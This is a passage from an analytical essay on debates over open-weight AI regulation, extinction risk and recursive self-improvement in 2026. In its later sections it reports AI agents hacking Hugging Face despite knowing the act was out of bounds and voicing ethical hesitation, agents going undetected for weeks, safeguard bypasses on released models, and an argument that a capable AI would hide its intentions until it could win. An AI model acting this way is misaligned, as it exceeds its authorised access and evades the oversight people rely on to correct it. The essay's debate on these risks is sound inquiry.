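- how to monitor and, if needed, regulate specific abilities of open models, if they are keeping up and Mythos turns out to be of little help to defenders.

The first half of Lambert's condition for considering regulation has largely been met, since evaluations show that open models are keeping up. The second half is unsettled, because the figure of 10,000 vulnerabilities counts those discovered rather than those repaired, and it comes from Anthropic.

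Regulating a narrow ability may be impractical. Lambert guesses that most hacking skill comes from making a model superhuman at coding, which is what many businesses want open models for. If he is right, a developer can't remove hacking skill without damaging coding ability, so a rule against dangerous hacking skill would also be a rule against the best open coding models. American law also wouldn't bind a Chinese developer publishing from China. Z.ai voluntarily delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks for safety checks, but Fasano and colleagues still got around the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts.

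### The op-ed against a ban

On 19 June Lambert and the technology writer Kevin Xu published their op-ed against banning open-source AI, after several newspapers and magazines had turned it down. They argue that open source helps students learn, lets inventors build cheaply, and restrains monopolies, as Linux did with Windows. They warn that limits aimed at China would hurt American start-ups that depend on Chinese models and push other countries toward Chinese technology. They accept that models near the frontier are "worth monitoring" but maintain that transparency makes open source safer, since many engineers can find and fix faults.

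That last claim is their weakest. Nobody can read billions of weights line by line the way programmers read source code, and most open-weight models aren't open source under Lambert's own stricter definition. Mowshowitz makes the same objection to the July open letter but doesn't mention the op-ed.

Lambert and Xu feared that the government would restrict open models "inadvertently or intentionally". They cited a new executive order on reviewing AI models and an export control that kept foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models. Neither banned open weights. The executive order called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement, as Lawfare explained in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). According to Techdirt, the export control applied to two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5,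 and came after someone had found a way around their safeguards.

Congress produced two relevant bills in July, which Mowshowitz describes in *AI #179 Part 2*. The FRONTIER Act would turn state rules such as SB 53 into federal law, and its full licensing scheme would apply only to companies with very large revenues and AI spending. Mowshowitz had not read the whole bill when he wrote this. He reports that an early critic agreed it wouldn't end open source but objected that a regulator could change the thresholds. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large providers to be able to cut off a model in a crisis. It covers only models that a company hosts, so downloaded weights are exempt.

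The real threat to open models was a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models, which some US officials were reportedly considering in late July. Lambert and Xu had warned a month earlier against using China as a pretext, and they were right to worry about that. Export controls could also restrict open models. Posting weights online makes them available to foreigners, so applying an order like the one in June to an open-weight model would in effect forbid its publication. Mowshowitz similarly thinks the AI Kill Switch Act changes nothing for a government that wants such a ban, because the government already has other tools.

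### The July letter and the replies

On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). Kimi K3's near-frontier performance had prompted the campaign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The signatories acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified copies are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need models as strong as the attackers' and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. By August, 235 companies had signed, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). One of the first was Arcee AI, which pays Lambert as an adviser.

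Axios reported in *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory to decline. In a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He was answering the letter and unnamed accusers, but Lambert had made a similar charge that month, accusing Anthropic of leading a campaign that would shut out its Chinese competitors. Amodei argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would protect Anthropic's business without making anyone safer, because the people likely to misuse a model are not legitimate US businesses. He asked for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

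This answers the charge that Anthropic wants a ban, but not the whole complaint about its commercial interests. Anthropic would still benefit from action against distillation. Equal tests would also favour closed models, because users can strip the safeguards out of open ones. SB 1047's testing duty would have had the same effect. Amodei has a good argument against the letter's optimism about defence. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years, and giving defenders more access would not close that gap.

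Mowshowitz was harsher about the letter, which he considered empty talk by companies that profit when models are free. His main point is that no law can both let anyone publish any open model they like and deal with catastrophic cyber risks, so legislators have to choose. He also mentions a partial alternative, in which outside researchers get full access to a model's internals while its weights stay private. That would serve some of the scientific purposes Lambert cares about, though the developer would again decide who gets access.

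Scott Alexander disputed that safety advocates were behind the push for restrictions. In the August post on Astral Codex Ten, which doesn't name Lambert, he wrote that most AI safety organisations had stayed "quietly neutral" and that he knew of none that made open weights a centrepiece of its activism. A few had proposed policies that open models could not comply with, but they regarded this as collateral damage. The evidence here mostly supports him, since the reported ban came from officials worried about China, but the policies he describes would still harm people who publish weights.

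Alexander's position is close to Lambert's. He would act in advance only against dangers where waiting for the "first foreshock" would be too late. He thinks this is true of AI takeover, because a capable AI would hide its intentions until it could win. He would not act in advance against hacking, because he expects criminals to do billions of dollars of damage and governments to then panic and ban open weights. Lambert wants to prevent that panic. Alexander doesn't address the problem that a ban after the first disaster would stop future releases but leave every downloaded copy in use.

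### The autumn of 2026

Mowshowitz predicted at the end of July that open models would probably reach Mythos's level within a year. They reached it in about a month, as measured by Anthropic's exploit tests. Lambert had treated the spread of these skills as inevitable, and in early October he argued that events so far had proved him right. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month with little visible harm. He wrote that even an accidental release of Mythos in April would have left the world "more or less fine", with more attacks but no sudden jump in risk.

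A run of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which people in the industry called Black October. It included PHP2Shell and GitLab. On 30 October Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his view, "but I'm nervous about it". He no longer thought "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how companies work with software, and he gave more credit to safety writers who had predicted instability but not collapse. He counted Mowshowitz, who had forecast "chaos" in April, among them.

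Lambert also pointed to an experiment by Epoch AI, whose staff used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox. He takes this as a reminder that an exploit is only one step in an attack, because the attacker still has to get victims to the site. That is true, but ordinary criminals are already good at luring people to websites. The rise in disclosures is hard to interpret because it could come from defenders using AI to find and report old flaws or from attackers forcing companies to admit to new ones. Only the second would show that the April warnings were right.

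## The Coxon resignation, the probability of extinction and self-improving AI

During the Mythos dispute, Lambert and most safety writers agreed that AI-assisted hacking was dangerous but disagreed about how much damage to expect. They disagree much more about extinction. That subject reached a mass audience on 9 September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic. Lambert published a reply the next day, which relies on his technical forecast from March that AI will speed up AI research without setting off runaway growth.

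### The resignation

Coxon announced on X that he was leaving over concerns that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety newsletter *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Coxon thought neither Anthropic nor its competitors were acting responsibly.

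Colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Fortune (2026) also quoted Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, as writing in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Marks said companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

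Other researchers had quit with similar warnings but drawn less attention than Coxon. To explain the difference, Fortune (2026) points out that when Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, there was no public backlash against AI to build on. By the spring of 2026 most Americans opposed new data centres, and three separate trackers of public opinion dated the change to February and March. Lambert similarly thinks that people had tried for years to alarm the public with little effect, and that events such as OpenAI's models hacking Hugging Face had made the public more receptive.

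Lambert believes Coxon acted sincerely and objects to the personal attacks on him. He also says Coxon arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal, and suspects that Coxon told advocacy groups in advance and asked them to spread the post. Lambert calls this opportunistic media coordination rather than a mass political campaign, because nobody involved knew how far the story would travel. Wang goes much further, alleging a premeditated effort by effective altruists. Lambert's version fits the polling better. Planning can get a story into a newspaper, but the same plan would probably have achieved little in 2023.

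Lambert has since moved somewhat toward the larger claim. In a November Interconnects piece about Nvidia (Lambert, 2026), he wrote of a "coordinated campaign of pressure from the AI safety community" with open models as a target. This is hard to reconcile with Scott Alexander's observation in August that most safety organisations had stayed neutral on open weights.

### Extinction and lesser disasters

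In the September essay on Interconnects, Lambert describes the probability of complete extinction "as being so low it isn't worth discussing". But he thinks cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and biological risks are worth debating, and he says it would be harmful to dismiss them because no such disaster has happened yet. He also complains that people use the term "existential risk" to mean very different things.

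The complaint is fair, because someone who thinks there is a 2% chance that AI kills everyone and an 8% chance that people survive but permanently lose control of their future could report a p(doom) of either 2% or 10%. But this ambiguity does not explain Lambert's disagreement with Hubinger, whom he credits with being clear, since both men were talking about the death of all humans. Lambert's essay also gives no estimate of the chance that people survive but permanently lose control, an outcome that is worse than any cyberattack and that many safety writers fear as much as extinction.

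Lambert also doesn't give a number for extinction itself. By the expected-deaths arithmetic, the risk would have to be far below 1% to not be worth discussing, and an estimate that confident needs support, just as Hubinger's does. Lambert gives a reason why lab employees would overestimate the danger, and argues that nobody has shown that the mechanism they fear is real.

His reason is that people at the frontier labs, Anthropic especially, "operate with a religious energy", and that living among them would distort anyone's view of technical progress. In *Where I stand on RSI*, a follow-up published nine days later, Lambert (2026) adds that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic were already anxious a year earlier and then saw thousands of AI agents doing useful work around them. He allows that the labs may have made frightening unpublished breakthroughs, but expects that the agents explain more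 of the alarm.

Culture can explain why many colleagues arrive at similar numbers, which makes their agreement weaker evidence but doesn't show that the numbers are wrong. Lambert's own evidence is that his friends outside the two companies share his impression, and they are a social circle too. Marks's remark about seniority is just as ambiguous. Senior staff know more about the models, but they have also spent the longest in the culture, and many joined because they already expected AI to become very powerful.

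Lambert concedes that these early believers "have been right again and again" and forecast AI's abilities better than he could have, but says this doesn't make their next forecast right. That is true, yet in April he held the false alarms over GPT-2 and GPT-4 against people who warned about open models. If he counts forecasters' mistakes about danger against them, he should also give some weight to their accurate forecasts of capabilities.

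### Recursive and lossy self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the mechanism that most worries the lab researchers. Salvaggio (2026) recounts in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

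Lambert's answer is an essay of March 2026, Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He argues that RSI depends on three assumptions:

- The loop is closed, so that models keep improving themselves and producing new models.
- The loop amplifies itself, so that each generation brings a bigger improvement than the one before.
- The loop keeps running without losing efficiency to friction.

He expects AI to become central to AI research but thinks friction will break all three assumptions. He calls the result lossy self-improvement (LSI) and predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

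Some of the friction arises because agents can optimise only narrow targets. They are good at improving a single measurable quantity, such as a model's error in predicting text, but a lower error doesn't guarantee that people will find the model more useful. In post-training, Lambert says, more than 90% of the challenge lies in the last 1–3% of performance, which developers have to gain without damaging the model's other abilities. He remembers the excitement during his doctorate about AutoML, a field that was meant to automate model design but never changed his job.

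Adding agents also brings diminishing returns. Agents running on similar models tend to propose similar solutions, and someone has to think of work for them. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some people can use 30 or 40. Lambert doubts that many could come up with 300 tasks a day, and he expects AI models to run into the same problem.

The remaining friction is human control of money and computing power. Companies may let agents run small optimisations that cost less than $1 million a day, but Lambert thinks they are unlikely to hand billions of dollars' worth of computing to AI systems working entirely alone. He thinks this slows progress only very slightly. It is probably also the easiest friction to remove, because it depends on managers' choices. If agents began to pick better experiments than people do, a company that kept people in charge would fall behind one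 that didn't.

Lambert expects AI to keep progressing under LSI. He told a reader in the comments on Interconnects that "we already have AGI", by his own definition of artificial general intelligence. In October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* that automating pretraining research within two to three years "feels reasonable", at least for the choice of architecture and data in the current class of models. He expects experiments to become far easier, but doesn't expect that to make the models dramatically different in nature.

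### Amdahl's law

Lambert illustrates the limit on parallel agents with Amdahl's law, which comes from computer architecture. Suppose a share *p* of a job can be split among *n* workers, while the rest has to go through one step at a time. Then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

More workers shrink *p*/*n* toward zero but leave 1 − *p* untouched, so the speedup can never exceed 1/(1 − *p*).

| Share of the work that agents can split | 10 agents | 100 agents | 10,000 agents | Upper limit |
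|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.99 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 99 | 100 |

If agents can split 90% of the work, going from 10 agents to 10,000 doesn't even double the speedup. Lambert makes this point, and it is correct as long as that share, *p*, stays fixed. But with 10,000 agents, raising *p* from 90% to 99% makes research about ten times faster. One of his readers asked whether the friction was fixed or "just today's bottleneck". Another asked whether researchers might eventually translate much of their work into tasks that are easy to verify, which AI already does well. Both questions are direct replies to Lambert, and Amdahl's law can't answer them because it takes *p* as an input.

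Even a fixed *p* allows very fast change. If a new generation of models takes 12 months to develop and 10% of that time is human work that nobody can speed up, a generation will still take at least 1.2 months, however many agents a company adds. Growth would not keep accelerating, but up to ten generations could arrive in a year. Lambert could therefore be right that progress will look linear but wrong about how much time that leaves for safety work.

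### Evidence on AI doing AI research

In their September debate, Lambert and JS Denain of Epoch AI also discussed the early evidence. Lambert considers Denain a step closer than himself to expecting the faster scenarios, but Denain didn't think the labs' published data was strong evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration was imminent. Denain was most struck that OpenAI researchers' spending on Codex, the company's coding agent, was doubling every month, though that might partly reflect people switching from ChatGPT. He also doubted that the labs had seen anything specific that would justify far more alarm than the public evidence does. He differed from Lambert mainly in emphasis, as he thought the public evidence was already enough to make AI's acceleration of its own progress a big deal.

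Stronger evidence came on 5 November. According to Salvaggio, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved in one year by as much as they previously would have in two, and it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. If the old pace is 1 and the new one is 2, AI assistance accounts for 0.8 of the increase and would by itself give a speedup of 1.8. Under Amdahl's law, that requires *p* to be at least 1 − 1/1.8, or 44%. This calculation is rough because it treats benchmark gains as quantities of work. It still suggests that AI already does a large share of the research, but a speedup of 1.8 is far from an explosion.

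There is reason to be careful with the estimate, because Anthropic commissioned the report, withheld the evidence METR found most useful, and was about to sell shares to the public. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) mentions the redactions and the share sale but concludes that a crude form of recursive improvement is already under way. Lambert would presumably add that benchmarks are the kind of narrow target on which he expects AI to do well.

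Lambert sees AI assistance mainly as a way to sustain progress while the cost of each improvement grows exponentially. Doubling the pace goes beyond sustaining it. But growth would run away only if the pace kept rising from one generation of models to the next, and comparing two periods can't show whether it will.

One of Lambert's supporting claims now looks weak. He wrote in September that nobody had seen efficiency gains accumulate and massively reduce the size and cost of models. Yet GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in exploit tests at less than a tenth of the size Lambert had guessed for Mythos, and most of 2026's Claude models stayed below SB 1047's compute threshold. Neither case shows that AI did the research behind the efficiency gains, which recursive self-improvement also requires.

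The better test of LSI is whether AI can acquire research judgement, which Lambert calls intuition and regards as central to a researcher's work. In September he accepted that designing and testing experiments could soon be ten times faster, but he did not accept this for coming up with hypotheses. He had been listening to a podcast with three AI researchers, John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill. He agreed with nearly everything they said about the limits of current methods, but their forecasts surprised him. According to the summary he published, Schulman expects AI to make AI researchers ten times as productive in about two years, and to surpass the top human experts at all computer-based work in three to four years. O'Neill said five to ten years for both, and named deciding which experiment to run next as a bottleneck.

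AI may also acquire judgement faster in some kinds of research than in others, so that *p* differs between them. An experiment on a model's performance can show within hours or days whether it was a good choice, and a developer can train a model on the outcome. The merit of a safety proposal may take years to become clear, and until then developers have only expert opinion to rely on. Lambert's friction would then slow work on safety more than work on capabilities, which is a reason to worry even if he is right that AI progress will be lossy.

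Lambert has said that "foundational, imagination-based AI breakthroughs" would move him from seeing RSI as a way to sustain progress toward seeing it as unpredictable or unstable. METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic can't show whether such a breakthrough has happened.

### Disaster without a fast takeoff

If Lambert is right about LSI, it is still a further step to say that extinction isn't worth discussing. The total probability has two parts:

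P(extinction) = P(fast takeoff) × P(extinction if fast) + P(slow progress) × P(extinction if slow)

Suppose, for illustration, that a fast takeoff has a 5% chance of happening and a 30% chance of killing everyone if it does, while slow progress has a 1% chance of killing everyone. The total risk of extinction is then about 2.5%. Ruling out a fast takeoff lowers it to 1%, which is still far from negligible. LSI is an argument about the chance of a fast takeoff, so to call the total risk negligible, Lambert also needs to show that slow progress is very safe.

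"Slow" progress may still be fairly fast. Lambert says his view is close to that of the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who does not expect superintelligence within the next eight years but thinks things will move fast enough to feel as if the people with short timelines were right. Hubinger's estimate covers ten years, so superintelligence arriving in year nine would fit both forecasts.

The most direct objection came from a reader of the September essay, who argued that the Hugging Face hack showed a substantial risk of losing control at present capabilities, even without RSI. Lambert reads such incidents more favourably. The agents were attempting the task they had been given, using skills nobody knew they had, and he calls it "a huge win" that they broadly do what people tell them. The reader replied that the agents knew the hack was out of bounds and sometimes voiced ethical hesitation, but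 that this very rarely limited what they did. Anyone who deploys AI widely will eventually give it a badly specified or malicious instruction, so obedience to the task isn't enough. The reader's argument is stronger. One hack is very far from extinction, but it shows that AI can fail dangerously before any intelligence explosion.

Lambert thinks the biggest short-term risk could be that the labs don't take safety seriously enough and haven't secured their own infrastructure. He notes that the misbehaviour at OpenAI unfolded over months and that in some cases the company didn't know about the hacks for weeks. He doubts that the company will stay cautious under financial pressure. He wants labs that can't do enough safety research themselves to be more open about what is happening, so that other scientists can help, and he wants the law to punish a lab whose AI commits crimes, even unintentionally.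 Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that security experts similarly argued after the resignation that the incidents on record call for tighter oversight rather than panic.

The same reader argued that the point about security counts against open models. If careless infrastructure is the main danger, a very capable open-weight model is worse than a closed one, because nobody can require the people who download it to secure anything. Lambert's remedies work better on a handful of companies than on thousands of anonymous users. They also depend on somebody noticing a problem in time. Slow progress gives people longer to correct mistakes, but by Lambert's account a leading lab took weeks to discover that its models were breaking into another company.
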